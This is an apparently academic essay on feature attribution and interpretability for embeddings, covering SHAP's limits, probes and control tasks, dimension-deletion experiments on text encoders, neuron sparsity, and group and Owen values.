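### Whether the scores describe the model

The objection so far is that SHAP describes the model rather than the data. Some critics also doubt that its description of the model is useful.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* argues that the scores depend on choices that don't affect the model's predictions. Suppose features A and B have a value of 1 together and 0 separately, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If we add a third feature, C, that is a perfect copy of B, the observational value function gives A 2/3 and B and C 1/6 each. The total credit for what B and C both measure therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If B is a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity and C is a seemingly harmless proxy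 for it, two fairness audits of effectively the same model can produce different scores.

The paper also considers a model that multiplies its inputs together, where the inputs are independent and average zero. As with parity, the expected output does not change until every input is known, so each input gets an equal share, $f(x)/d$. Every item therefore has a flat profile, even if one of its values is a hundred times larger than the rest.

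A third example uses the model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, whose only input has a standard normal distribution. Someone with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2 when the average is 0, so the SHAP value is +2. The person might conclude that increasing $x$ would raise the output, but any change to $x$ would lower it. The paper concludes that Shapley values are a poor general way to measure importance and that each use needs its own method.

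*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this kind of example to any method with two properties. First, the scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. Second, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score must depend only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

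An analyst wants to use one feature's score on one item to decide between two hypotheses about how the output changes when that feature moves a little. For example, the output might rise or fall, or it might respond or stay constant. The theorem says that for any decision rule based on the scores,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the probability of accepting the second hypothesis when it is true, and specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true. Both are worst-case values over the possible models. Tossing a coin already reaches the bound on these two probabilities, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

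The proof relies on the model's behaviour away from the item being explained. If a model has one feature, distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, the SHAP value for an item at 0.1 is the output at 0.1 minus the average output. Two models could both output 0 everywhere within 0.2 of the item but differ outside that range. If the first averages 0 outside the range, its score is 0. If the second averages −1.25 there, its overall average is −1 and its score is 1. By the same method, Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a model with any chosen local behaviour and any chosen score.

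The theorem assumes that the baseline data include some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood of interest, which they nearly always do. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this, but linear models don't, and for them the scores do reveal the local behaviour. The theorem as stated doesn't cover a random forest like the one in the Hindi study because the forest's output moves in steps, though a similar construction with steps would work within the forest's range of outputs.

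The result is narrower than its title suggests. It concerns one item at a time and the worst case over all models in the class, and it doesn't cover information in the data. It is compatible with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' theorem about scores of zero across the extended support, because that theorem uses scores at many points.

A worst case might be rare among models that people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks on real tabular and image data. They moved single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores predicted how the outputs changed. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing. Simple gradients sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. They recommend testing the effect directly by changing the input and running the model again.

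Other critics use a different standard of relevance. For models with on-off inputs, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) counts a feature as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. It shows that exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant feature and nonzero for an irrelevant one. This matters to an analyst who takes a zero to mean that the feature isn't needed for the prediction, though it may not matter to someone who wants to know how far the feature typically moves the output.

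### Probes, control tasks and removal

Researchers who want to know what an embedding contains usually train a probe, a simple model that predicts a property from the embedding. If a linear probe can tell singular nouns from plural ones on words it has not seen, the embedding carries linearly usable information about grammatical number. A probe trained on one dimension measures the information that dimension carries by itself. In the examples above, it would succeed on either of the two perfect copies and fail on the noise dimension, and both results are correct if the question is only what information each dimension carries.

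However, a probe can succeed for the wrong reason, by recognising words and memorising their labels. With 200 dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 200 words, even a meaningless one. This is harmless if the test words are new, but many language models produce a different vector each time a word occurs, so the same word may appear in both the training and test data.

A control task measures how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising words. The researcher gives each word a random label, keeps that label wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The embedding should not encode an invented label, so any accuracy above chance must come from memorisation. If a probe reaches 95% on the real property and 90% on the random labels, memorisation could explain most of its accuracy. The real result is much stronger evidence if the control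 accuracy is near chance. In the Hindi study, none of the test words appeared in the forest's training data, so accuracy on random labels would have been about 50% anyway.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. This is the more serious weakness of probes, and control tasks don't address it. For example, a probe may be able to predict each applicant's sex from an embedding of their job application, even though the hiring model uses only directions related to experience. The probe's accuracy shows that the hiring model could use this embedding to discriminate by sex, but it doesn't show that the model does so.

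To test whether a model uses a property, researchers remove the property from the model's vectors and see whether its behaviour changes. They usually find directions that carry the property, delete them from every vector, and repeat until a new linear probe does no better than chance. They then run the original model on the edited vectors. If its outputs change much more than they do after deleting the same number of random directions, the model probably relied on the property or on something closely tied to it.

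The distinction between weights and patterns also matters when deleting a direction. In the suppressor example, the best probe has weights $(1, -1)$. Deleting that direction leaves both coordinates equal to $d + z/2$, from which a new probe can still get 57% of the items right. Deleting the direction of the pattern, $(1, 0)$, removes the information and leaves only the noise.

Removal tests also have weaknesses. Deleting a direction can damage other properties that share it, so a change in behaviour may have another cause. The edited vectors may be unlike any the model was trained on, which is also a problem for interventional SHAP. A non-linear model may still be able to use a property that no linear probe can find.

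### The case for measuring use

Defenders of attribution can accept most of this and reply that importance scores should measure what the model uses. Someone auditing a hiring model wants to know what affects its decisions, so information the model does not use is irrelevant. Janzing and colleagues take essentially this position. The 2020 critique of Shapley values also reports that other researchers find it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect on the output.

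On this view, the high score for the noise dimension is correct. Holding that dimension at its average would cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 63%, so the model depends on it heavily. Haufe and colleagues do not really disagree. They contrast a surgeon, who needs a map of the signal to know which brain tissue produces a function, with engineers building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate. The engineers should use any channel that improves the decoding, including one that only measures noise.

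The reply is convincing for linear models, where a SHAP value is exactly the change in output from replacing a dimension with its mean. It is weaker for complicated models, partly because of the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues. Auditors also need to know what a model uses a feature for. As *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out, a model may use an attribute only to remove variation related to it from other variables. A high score for an applicant's sex could mean the model is correcting for sex rather than favouring men.

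In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attributions track what a network uses. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and put a faint watermark on some of the photographs. In one version of the training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, and the networks learned to rely on it. Their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was equally common in both classes. The study also trained networks on two other versions, one with the watermark equally common in both classes and one without it.

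All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark about equally in all three versions, although it should have scored much higher in the first if attributions tracked this reliance. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance of that area, while its link to the class during training explained at most 3%.

This is a serious problem for anyone using such methods to look for shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the highlighting was simply false. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on watermarked images, so the watermarks were affecting their outputs. The study also used pixels and mostly gradient-based methods, and the effect shrank when bright areas had small numerical values instead of large ones, which suggests that large input values were inflating the scores. Interventional SHAP on an embedding should be less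 prone to this, at least for linear models, because it measures each dimension from its mean.

The argument from auditing is also weak for the Hindi forest, which makes no decisions about anyone. The forest is a probe, as are the models that predicted pitch from speaker embeddings. SHAP values for a probe describe how that probe combined the dimensions. The forest's accuracy on unseen words is the evidence that the word vectors carry the information, and retraining on parts of the vectors gives evidence about where they carry it.

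## Is the signal in trained embeddings spread, repeated or concentrated?

Researchers can find out where an embedding carries a signal by deleting some of its dimensions and measuring how well the rest perform. If an analyst can safely discard the low-scoring dimensions, the signal must be concentrated in the others. If many dimensions share the signal, they may hold separate parts of it or overlapping copies.

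| Arrangement of the signal | Delete one dimension | Keep a random half | Keep a few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated in a few dimensions | Large loss for those few, none for the others | Varies widely from draw to draw | No loss if they are the right few |
| Separate small parts | Tiny loss every time | Accuracy falls from 92% to 84% | Large loss, whichever few they are |
| Overlapping copies | No loss | Little loss | Little loss, and a random few do nearly as well as the best |

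The figures for separate parts come from the earlier two-class example, with 768 independent dimensions and a small shift in each.

If single dimensions are the wrong unit, ranking them should help little when the axes are arbitrary, but it may help a lot when the network favors those axes. If importance scores do not measure information, deleting a low-scoring dimension may still cause a large loss, so deleting dimensions and retraining is the better test of the information they carry.

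Deleting half of the dimensions is a fairly weak test. A fall in accuracy from 92% to 84% is a relative loss of less than 10%, which is compatible with dimensions that carry separate parts of the signal. Deleting more dimensions is more informative. In the same example, accuracy is 67% when only a tenth of them remain.

### Deleting half of a text embedding

Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, ran this experiment on six text encoders, which are models that turn a text into an embedding. They used 14 retrieval tasks, in which the system ranks documents by how similar their embeddings are to the query's embedding, and 12 classification tasks. The middle columns of the table give the share of its full score that each encoder kept when using only a random half of its dimensions, averaged over ten draws. The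 last two columns come from a separate experiment that deleted one dimension at a time.

| Encoder | Dimensions | Retrieval score kept | Classification score kept | Single deletions that raise retrieval | Single deletions that raise classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 768 | 97.7% | 96.6% | 77% | 32% |
| Contriever | 768 | 87.3% | 95.4% | 65% | 52% |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 95.9% | 97.7% | 30% | 42% |
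| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 99.6% | 98.2% | 65% | 47% |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 384 | 94.6% | 97.4% | 30% | 47% |
| Sentence-T5 | 768 | 95.9% | 97.8% | 27% | 36% |

The paper's abstract reports a loss of less than 10%, which is true of every figure here except Contriever's retrieval score, which fell by 12.7%. The ten draws gave similar results, which suggests the signal is not concentrated in a handful of dimensions, because a random half would often miss some of them.

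Removing more dimensions also did surprisingly little damage. Five of the six encoders kept at least 80% of their original performance until about 80% of their dimensions were gone. E5-Mistral kept 90% of its performance with a tenth of its dimensions. Takeshita and colleagues also compared document rankings before and after deleting half of each vector, and found a rank correlation above 0.8 for every encoder. If the dimensions were independent and varied equally, the correlation would be about 0.69, so the information they carry probably overlaps to some extent.

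Reporting a shortened embedding's score as a percentage of the full embedding's score can understate how much it loses when guessing already scores well. On a balanced two-class task, where guessing gets 50%, a fall from 90% to 81% accuracy keeps 90% of the score but loses more than a fifth of the advantage over guessing.

This problem is more serious in the paper's experiments on two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers deleted half of the last hidden vector, which the model converts into probabilities for the next word. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, the models with shortened vectors kept at least 96% of their original scores. But they all scored exactly 50.07%, which is the share of questions in that test that have no answer. A system that never answered would get the same score, so this result is not evidence that any ability survived. On GSM8K, a set of maths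 word problems, accuracy fell from about 76% to less than 5%. The model uses the shortened vector for every word of a solution, so errors probably accumulate.

### Dimensions that seem to do harm

Takeshita and colleagues deleted each of the 1,024 dimensions of E5-large, one at a time, and the model's average classification score stayed between about 0.7140 and 0.7146, a range of less than 0.1% of the score. These leave-one-out scores vary very little, although the embedding works well.

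Of the 1,024 deletions, 430 raised the score. The paper calls the dimensions removed in these cases "degrading" and reports many in every encoder, scattered evenly along the vector. It suggests that this is why random deletion does so little damage, since the effects of removing helpful and harmful dimensions together largely cancel out.

Cancellation can't be the whole explanation, because the effects of deleting dimensions are not additive. Deleting a random half of E5-large's dimensions lowers its classification score by about 0.016. If deleting the other half lowered it by the same amount, an embedding with no dimensions would still score 0.68. The remaining dimensions must therefore matter much more as others are deleted, which is expected if they carry overlapping information.

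Many of the degrading dimensions may also have no real effect. Deleting such a dimension still changes a few predictions on a finite test set, and these changes can raise the score as easily as lower it. Not all the proportions in the table are close to half, but noise could still produce them because every deletion is scored on the same test items, so the errors can go in the same direction. MPNet's proportion drops from 77% in retrieval to 32% in classification, so most of the dimensions that degrade its retrieval are not harmful in general.

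The best evidence against noise would be the same dimensions doing harm in many datasets. The researchers checked this on 13 retrieval datasets. No dimension was degrading in all 13, but more than 20% of MPNet's dimensions were degrading in five, which they take as a sign of shared harm. They give no figure for the overlap expected by chance. If each dimension had a 40% chance of being degrading in each dataset, independently, the share that was degrading in exactly five would be

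$$\binom{13}{5}(0.4)^5(0.6)^8 \approx 22\%$$

With a 50% chance it would be 16%, so the comparison is only approximate. Even so, the reported overlap does not clearly differ from chance.

Deleting only the degrading dimensions improved Sentence-T5's retrieval score. But the main text mentions no separate data for choosing the dimensions, so the gain could come from picking dimensions whose deletion helped by chance. With Contriever, deleting any one of the 498 degrading dimensions raised the score, but deleting them all together lowered it. A leave-one-out score is therefore a poor guide to the effect of deleting many dimensions.

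E5-Mistral seems to have some harmful dimensions. The researchers identified 32 outlier dimensions with unusually large or small average values. Deleting them gave a retrieval score of 0.651, compared with 0.626 for deleting 32 others. This gain is not a selection effect, because the researchers picked the outliers by their values rather than their effect on performance, and scores varied by only about 0.0006 across ten random sets of 32. In the other five encoders, deleting the outliers made no more difference than deleting other dimensions. Outliers therefore can't explain why all six encoders tolerate truncation (cutting a vector short), though they may contribute in E5-Mistral.

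### Whether overlap explains the robustness

Takeshita and colleagues tested two other explanations. Embeddings are often anisotropic, meaning that they occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading out in every direction, and their dimensions are often correlated. Either property could explain why deleting dimensions does little harm. The researchers trained BERT and T5, two older language models, to give related sentences similar vectors, and saved copies during training. As training went on, T5's embeddings became less anisotropic, their dimensions became less correlated, and their full-size performance improved. But the halved embeddings kept about the same share of the full score throughout, roughly 98% to 102%. The researchers concluded that neither property explains the robustness.

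That conclusion seems too strong. The share kept correlated with the two measures of anisotropy (0.36 and −0.47) and with the average correlation between dimensions (0.45). These correlations are moderate, but all three have the sign that the rejected explanations predict. The properties also varied very little during training, with the average correlation between dimensions staying at roughly 0.09.

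An average correlation of 0.09 can go with a great deal of redundancy. Suppose that each of 768 dimensions is a random mixture of the same $r$ independent variables. The average absolute correlation between two dimensions is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi r}}$$

which equals 0.09 when $r$ is about 79. If the reported average ignores signs, it is therefore what one would expect from an embedding with only 79 independent variables. Any 79 of its dimensions would normally determine the other 689 exactly, although no two dimensions look alike. This is a stronger kind of overlap than pairs of copies, and an analyst who checks only pairwise correlations would miss it.

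A comparison with larger differences in isotropy does find a connection. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano studied encoders whose embedding of a text depends on a written instruction. They gave the encoders 10,000 Wikipedia texts with instructions for different tasks and estimated the intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions needed to describe how the embeddings are arranged. For gte-Qwen2, it was 22 with classification instructions, 11 with clustering instructions, and 32 to 38 with instructions for retrieval or judging sentence similarity. Isotropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.005 for classification and clustering and about 0.08 for the other tasks.

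Truncation also affected classification and retrieval differently. With only 8 of its 3,584 dimensions, gte-Qwen2 classified texts almost as well as before. With two, it scored 76.3, above the 75.7 that E5-large reached with all 1,024. Retrieval scores declined steadily for every encoder, although gte-Qwen2 lost only about 1.5 points at 512 dimensions.

Intrinsic dimension does not explain every case. The encoder SFR-2 also classified well with 8 dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension with classification instructions was 37, slightly higher than the 35 for retrieval documents. Its isotropy, however, followed the expected pattern. The classification tasks were also rather easy to compress, since most had two classes and several concerned sentiment.

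### Why retrieval needs more of the vector

Researchers also test the two kinds of task differently. For classification, they train a new classifier on the remaining dimensions, so its weights can adjust to make up for the missing dimensions. For retrieval, they usually compare the shortened vectors directly, without retraining. This difference may explain some of the apparent fragility of retrieval.

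The number of distinctions a task requires also matters. Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, shortened embeddings and stored each remaining number with fewer bits. A full gte-Qwen2 embedding is 114,688 bits. With at most 0.01% of that, or 11 bits per text, it kept 99.5% of its classification score but only 5.9% of its retrieval score. Eleven bits allow at most 2,048 different vectors, which is enough to separate positive reviews from negative ones but too few to rank a large collection of documents. With 1% of the storage, gte-Qwen2 kept 96% of its retrieval score.

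Retrieval does not always need so many dimensions. *Benchmarking Embedding Models for ESG Data* (2026) used principal component analysis to cut embeddings to 16 dimensions, and for nearly all models retrieval quality hardly fell. For text-embedding-3-small it rose on the English data, from 0.964 to 0.980 out of 1. Such high scores suggest that the right documents were easy to find, so the result probably reflects the dataset more than retrieval in general.

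Average scores can also hide losses on unusual queries. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that retrieval quality improves with the number of dimensions according to a power law. It suggests that, beyond a certain point, extra dimensions mainly help with rare features, which have little effect on the average. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that the number of dimensions needed by the best possible embeddings grows only logarithmically with the amount of data, but a trained encoder may use its dimensions less efficiently.

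### Embeddings trained for truncation

Matryoshka training teaches some encoders to tolerate truncation by adding terms to the training objective so that the first 64, 128 or 256 dimensions, for example, also work as embeddings by themselves. If ordinary embeddings kept separate parts of the signal in separate dimensions, this training should give a clear advantage at every length.

In *To MRL or not to MRL*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026) compared eight public encoders, four with Matryoshka training and four without, on 24 tasks. They found little overall difference in robustness to removing dimensions, though among the smaller encoders, the Matryoshka models had some advantage when very few dimensions were kept. Because these encoders differ in many other ways, the researchers also trained five pairs that differed only in the use of Matryoshka training. The ordinary versions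 nearly always performed better until about 80% of the dimensions were removed. Beyond that, the Matryoshka versions performed better, and their lead grew as more dimensions were removed.

Matryoshka training also made the early dimensions vary much more than the later ones, which suggests the early ones hold more of the information. Training can therefore concentrate a signal somewhat, but most of the robustness is there without Matryoshka training. One limitation is that the five pairs of models were fairly small and trained on a modest set of sentence pairs.

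### Diffused redundancy in vision models

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) had already found the same pattern in image classifiers. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, they trained linear probes on random selections of neurons from the layer before the output. In ResNet50, a probe using 20% of that layer's 2,048 neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They called this diffused redundancy because the same information is repeated in neurons scattered throughout the layer.

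How redundant the same layer looked depended heavily on what the probe had to predict. On CIFAR-10, 90% of ResNet50's neurons could be discarded while keeping at least 90% of the accuracy. On a dataset with 102 kinds of flower, only 20% could be discarded.

Nanda and colleagues also compared random neurons with the same number of top principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. Above about 20% of the layer's size, the two did about equally well, as one would expect if a moderate random selection of neurons captures most of the layer's main variation. The redundancy faded when they trained networks with narrower layers. When the layer had only eight neurons, a probe needed about 90% of them.

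A training penalty that reduces correlations between neurons had almost no effect on the redundancy. This is consistent with the calculation with 79 underlying variables, where the dimensions overlap heavily despite low pairwise correlations. Random neurons clearly outperformed the same number of random directions. The two should have performed alike if the layer's axes were arbitrary, so the axes probably aren't arbitrary, even though no small set of neurons holds the signal.

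Deleting neurons reduced accuracy mainly on a few classes, so an analyst who checks only average accuracy could remove most of the information about one class without noticing.

### The case for concentration

In *Few Dimensions are Enough*, Fukuhata and Kano (2025) found that very few of the dimensions in BERT's output vector are needed. They fine-tuned BERT separately on eight language tasks using all 768 dimensions, then kept only two or three at test time, without retraining. They chose the best of many random combinations using validation data and measured performance on separate test data.

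The best pair of dimensions gave 94.2% accuracy on sentiment, compared with 94.8% for the whole vector, and 87.9% compared with 88.7% on deciding whether a sentence answers a question. The clear exception was MNLI, which requires deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 83.2% with the whole vector to 75.1% with the best pair. Fukuhata and Kano conclude that most of these tasks need only two or three dimensions, and that task-specific learning strongly affects only certain sparse parts of the network.

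A sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use at most $k$ neurons, so it can test whether a language model concentrates a feature in a few of them. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained such probes for over 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, they found single neurons that seemed dedicated to features such as whether a text is Python code. In the early layers, features such as two-word phrases needed combinations of neurons that each responded to many unrelated things. Representations became sparser on average as models grew, but some features split into finer ones and others did not change.

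Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, provide stronger evidence because they tested what the model itself uses. To find the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are", they ranked neurons by a gradient-based attribution score and kept the highest-scoring ones. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each position in the sentence, were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly when the rest were held at their average values.

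These neurons belong to the model's MLP layers, which apply an activation function to each neuron separately and so have a privileged basis. Each layer then mixes the activations linearly into an output vector without one. When Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients to search that output vector, they needed about 100 times as many dimensions as they had needed neurons. Since the output vector is just a linear function of the activations, whether a signal looks concentrated can depend largely on where the analyst measures it. Gurnee and colleagues likewise saw no reason to expect sparsity in the residual stream, which has no privileged basis.

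*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites research that traced arithmetic to small sets of neurons, including some that detect whether a number falls within a certain range.

### A few dimensions or many copies

A few dimensions may be enough to recover the signal even if it isn't concentrated in them, because many others may hold copies of it. Researchers can tell these cases apart by comparing the chosen dimensions with the same number picked at random, and by deleting the chosen dimensions and testing whether the rest are still enough.

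The BERT results look more like copies on the first check. Fukuhata and Kano tried only 75 random sets of three dimensions, out of about 75 million possible sets from the 768 dimensions. The best set reached 94.3% on sentiment, and the fifth best reached 92.9%. If a set scores this well whenever it includes at least one good dimension, about 17 of the 768 must be good for five sets out of 75 to do so. If all three dimensions have to be good, the number is about 310. These are rough estimates from a small sample, but either way the signal is not confined to one pair of dimensions.

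Fine-tuning probably creates these copies. Training a network to separate two classes can push almost every item towards one of two points, and any one dimension in which those points differ is then enough to separate the classes. When the researchers froze BERT and trained only new layers on top, sentiment accuracy was 78.4% instead of 94.8%. Performance on a grammar task dropped to zero, which means no better than chance. So the result about two or three dimensions applies to vectors that training has reshaped for one task, and may not apply to a general-purpose embedding.

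Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, compared chosen neurons with random ones. They used MLP neurons at the last token of the prompt to predict whether three language models were about to give a false answer. They chose the neurons on one dataset and trained probes on others. Selection helped when the probe could use very few neurons, but random sets were competitive when it could use more. They concluded that the signal is distributed across many neurons. A privileged basis therefore doesn't guarantee that every signal will be concentrated.

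Small weights can be mistaken for a weak signal, as in *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models. A probe on the residual stream had weights clustered near zero, with no large outliers, while a probe on sparse autoencoder features had a few large weights. The paper interprets the small weights as evidence that most residual dimensions carry less signal, but the residual probe was more accurate.

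The sparse probes of Gurnee and colleagues do not settle the question either. Finding one neuron that identifies Python code doesn't rule out others that do it nearly as well, and the researchers say that firm conclusions about dedicated neurons are not yet possible.

The second check favours concentration in the study of subject–verb agreement. When Arora and colleagues also held the 200 chosen neurons at their average values and left the others alone, the model's preference for the correct verb almost disappeared. The preference should have survived if the remaining neurons had held good copies of the signal. This is a narrow grammatical behaviour, tested in short sentences built from templates, so it may not be typical of what language models do.

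Whether the signal is spread, repeated or concentrated depends on the task and on which vector the analyst examines. In text encoders, classification signals appear to overlap heavily, particularly when an instruction tells the encoder what to classify. Retrieval uses more of the vector, but it also usually still works after removing a random half of the dimensions. Fine-tuned BERT seems to hold many usable copies of simple signals, while MNLI needs more dimensions. Inside MLP layers, a few neurons can be both sufficient and necessary for a behaviour, but the signals that predict false answers are spread more widely.

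## Does scoring groups or new axes recover what single scores miss?

When many dimensions hold overlapping parts of a signal, the simplest alternative to scoring them one at a time is to score the whole embedding, or a block of it, as a single unit. For more detail, an analyst can score new directions or search for a small set of components that keeps the model working.

### The whole embedding as one player

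Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, apply the Shapley formula to groups of features. The analyst first divides the features into groups that don't overlap, and each group then joins a coalition or stays out as a whole. With a set $\mathcal{G}$ of $g$ groups, the value of group $G$ is

$$\phi_G = \sum_{T \subseteq \mathcal{G} \setminus \{G\}} \frac{|T|!\,(g-|T|-1)!}{g!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup G) - v(T)\bigr]$$

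where $|T|$ counts groups, not features. In the hospital example there are two groups, the embedding of the doctor's notes and the patient's age, so the sum has two terms:

$$\phi_{\text{notes}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\text{notes}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\text{notes, age}) - v(\text{age})\bigr]$$

Scoring the whole notes embedding as one group and age as another takes four payoffs, while scoring all 769 inputs separately involves $2^{769}$ coalitions. The notes get 0.80 and age gets 0.24, and the notes' score doesn't depend on how many dimensions the embedding has.

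Grouping also removes much of the problem with mixed vectors. If the whole embedding is one player, interventional SHAP replaces it with another patient's whole vector instead of swapping single dimensions. The model then receives only real embeddings, although SHAP may still pair the embedding of a 90-year-old's notes with an age of 20.

For the Hindi forest, however, a group score for the whole word vector is useless. The vector is the forest's only input, so by efficiency its score equals the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which the analyst already knew.

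The analyst could divide the vector into blocks, but the size of a block affects its score. In the hospital model, a block of $n$ dimensions has an aggregate score of $0.80\sqrt{n/768}$, so any 70 dimensions together outrank age. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by type or by how strongly they depend on each other. They say there is no gold standard for grouping and that trying several groupings can help. In their example, a model predicts car insurance claims from 23 features, which they divide into three groups. For a 60-year-old man with a red sports car and three recent claims, personal information lowered the predicted probability of a claim and track record raised it. That explanation is easy to follow because the groups have names, unlike blocks of embedding dimensions.

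The choice of groups also affects how credit is divided when several groups carry the same information. Suppose only the patient's age matters, the notes state it, and the payoff is the information available. The notes and the age variable then each get half the credit. If the hospital splits the notes into two embeddings that both reveal the age, each of the three copies gets a third, so the notes' total rises to two-thirds.

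### When the members' scores add up to the group's

Many analysts already have a SHAP value for every dimension and want to add up the values within each group. Jullum and colleagues prove that, for each item, this sum equals the group's own Shapley value when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are independent.

They use the observational value function. Under the interventional one, the first condition is enough, because the payoff splits into a separate game for each group no matter how strongly the groups are correlated. The sum is therefore always exact for a linear model with interventional SHAP.

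The equality can fail when features in different groups interact. Suppose the output is $a\,x_1 x_2$, the product of age and two embedding dimensions, where all three are independent and have mean zero. As with parity, the last player added contributes the entire output. The table gives each player's share of the output.

| Method | Age | Each dimension | Embedding in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, three players | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
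| Group Shapley values, two players | 1/2 | none | 1/2 |
| Owen values | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

More generally, if an interaction joins age with $m$ dimensions, the dimensions' individual SHAP values add up to $m/(m+1)$ of it, while the same dimensions scored as one group get half. For the part of a six-level decision tree that depends jointly on age and five dimensions, these shares are five-sixths and a half.

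An interaction between age and only one dimension causes no such gap when the features are independent, because both methods split it in half. This matches a simulation by Jullum and colleagues, in which adding products of two features from different groups to a linear model caused no gap. They report a large gap in another simulation, which used a non-linear model with independent features. But that model's interactions also involved only two features each, so the gap must have another cause, perhaps sampling error in the payoffs, which they estimated from 1,000 random draws.

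In the simulations, the two methods gave different results when features in different groups were correlated. Correlation within a group had fairly little effect. The methods nearly agreed even when it reached 0.87, as long as the correlation between groups was small.

### Dividing a group's credit among its members

The Owen value, in the last row of the table, keeps the group's total and also gives each member a score. It averages over orders of arrival, like the Shapley value, but uses only those orders in which the members of each group arrive together. Let $M$ be the set of groups and $B$ the group that contains player $i$. If $R$ is the set of other groups that have already arrived, and $Q$ contains all of their members, then

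$$\Omega_i = \sum_{R \subseteq M \setminus \{B\}}\ \sum_{T \subseteq B \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{|M|\,|B|\binom{|M|-1}{|R|}\binom{|B|-1}{|T|}}\,\bigl[v(Q \cup T \cup \{i\}) - v(Q \cup T)\bigr]$$

*Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such values for explaining AI systems, illustrates the difference with fraud detection. If several related warning signs are treated as a single player, the analyst learns what they contribute together but not which of them mattered. The Owen value gives both the group's contribution and each sign's share of it. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) uses the Owen value to score past load as one group alongside the other inputs, then divides that group's score among the seven days it covers.

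Seven days are easier to interpret than 768 unnamed dimensions. In the linear hospital model, each dimension's Owen value equals its SHAP value, so importance is spread as evenly across the dimensions in the group as it was before grouping.

Grouping may not reduce the computation either. *ShapBPT* (2026) works through an example with six players in groups of two, three and one. The Owen value of a player in the group of two needs 8 marginal contributions, compared with 32 for the Shapley value. But with age in one group and 768 dimensions in the other, a single dimension needs $2^{768}$ marginal contributions under both methods. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) reduces the work by nesting small groups inside larger ones. This suits images, where neighbouring pixels form regions and regions form objects, but embedding dimensions have no natural neighbours.

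### Two ways to add up SHAP values

An analyst who sums SHAP values over a whole dataset has to choose when to take absolute values. In the hospital model, each of the 768 independent dimensions of the notes has an aggregate SHAP value of 0.029. Adding these gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^{768} E|\phi_j| = 768 \times \frac{0.798}{\sqrt{768}} \approx 22.1$$

The alternative is to add the signed SHAP values for each item first, and only then take the absolute value and average over items:

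$$E\,\Bigl|\sum_{j=1}^{768}\phi_j\Bigr| \approx 0.80$$

Only the second figure measures how far the embedding typically moves a prediction. For any one patient, some dimensions push the risk up and others push it down, and most of these pushes cancel. The first figure leaves out this cancellation, so it is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{768}$, or about 28. It makes the notes look 92 times as important as age, although they move the prediction only about three times as far as age does.

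No fixed correction factor would repair the first figure. If every pair of contributions has a correlation of $c$, it is too large by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{768}{1 + 767c}}$$

This is 9.4 for a correlation of 0.01 and 3.1 for a correlation of 0.1. The analyst doesn't need a correction anyway, because the SHAP software has already calculated each item's signed values.

Positive and negative scores should not always be allowed to cancel. In *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022) used gradients instead of SHAP values to make a heat map for every component of an image embedding, and wanted to combine the maps into one. If part of an image scores −1, 1, 0 and 0 across four components, its average is zero, the same as if every score were zero. A signed average can therefore hide a part that affects the embedding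 strongly, which is a good reason to avoid it when no later model uses the embedding. But when a model adds the contributions, two that cancel leave its prediction unchanged, and the total should reflect that.

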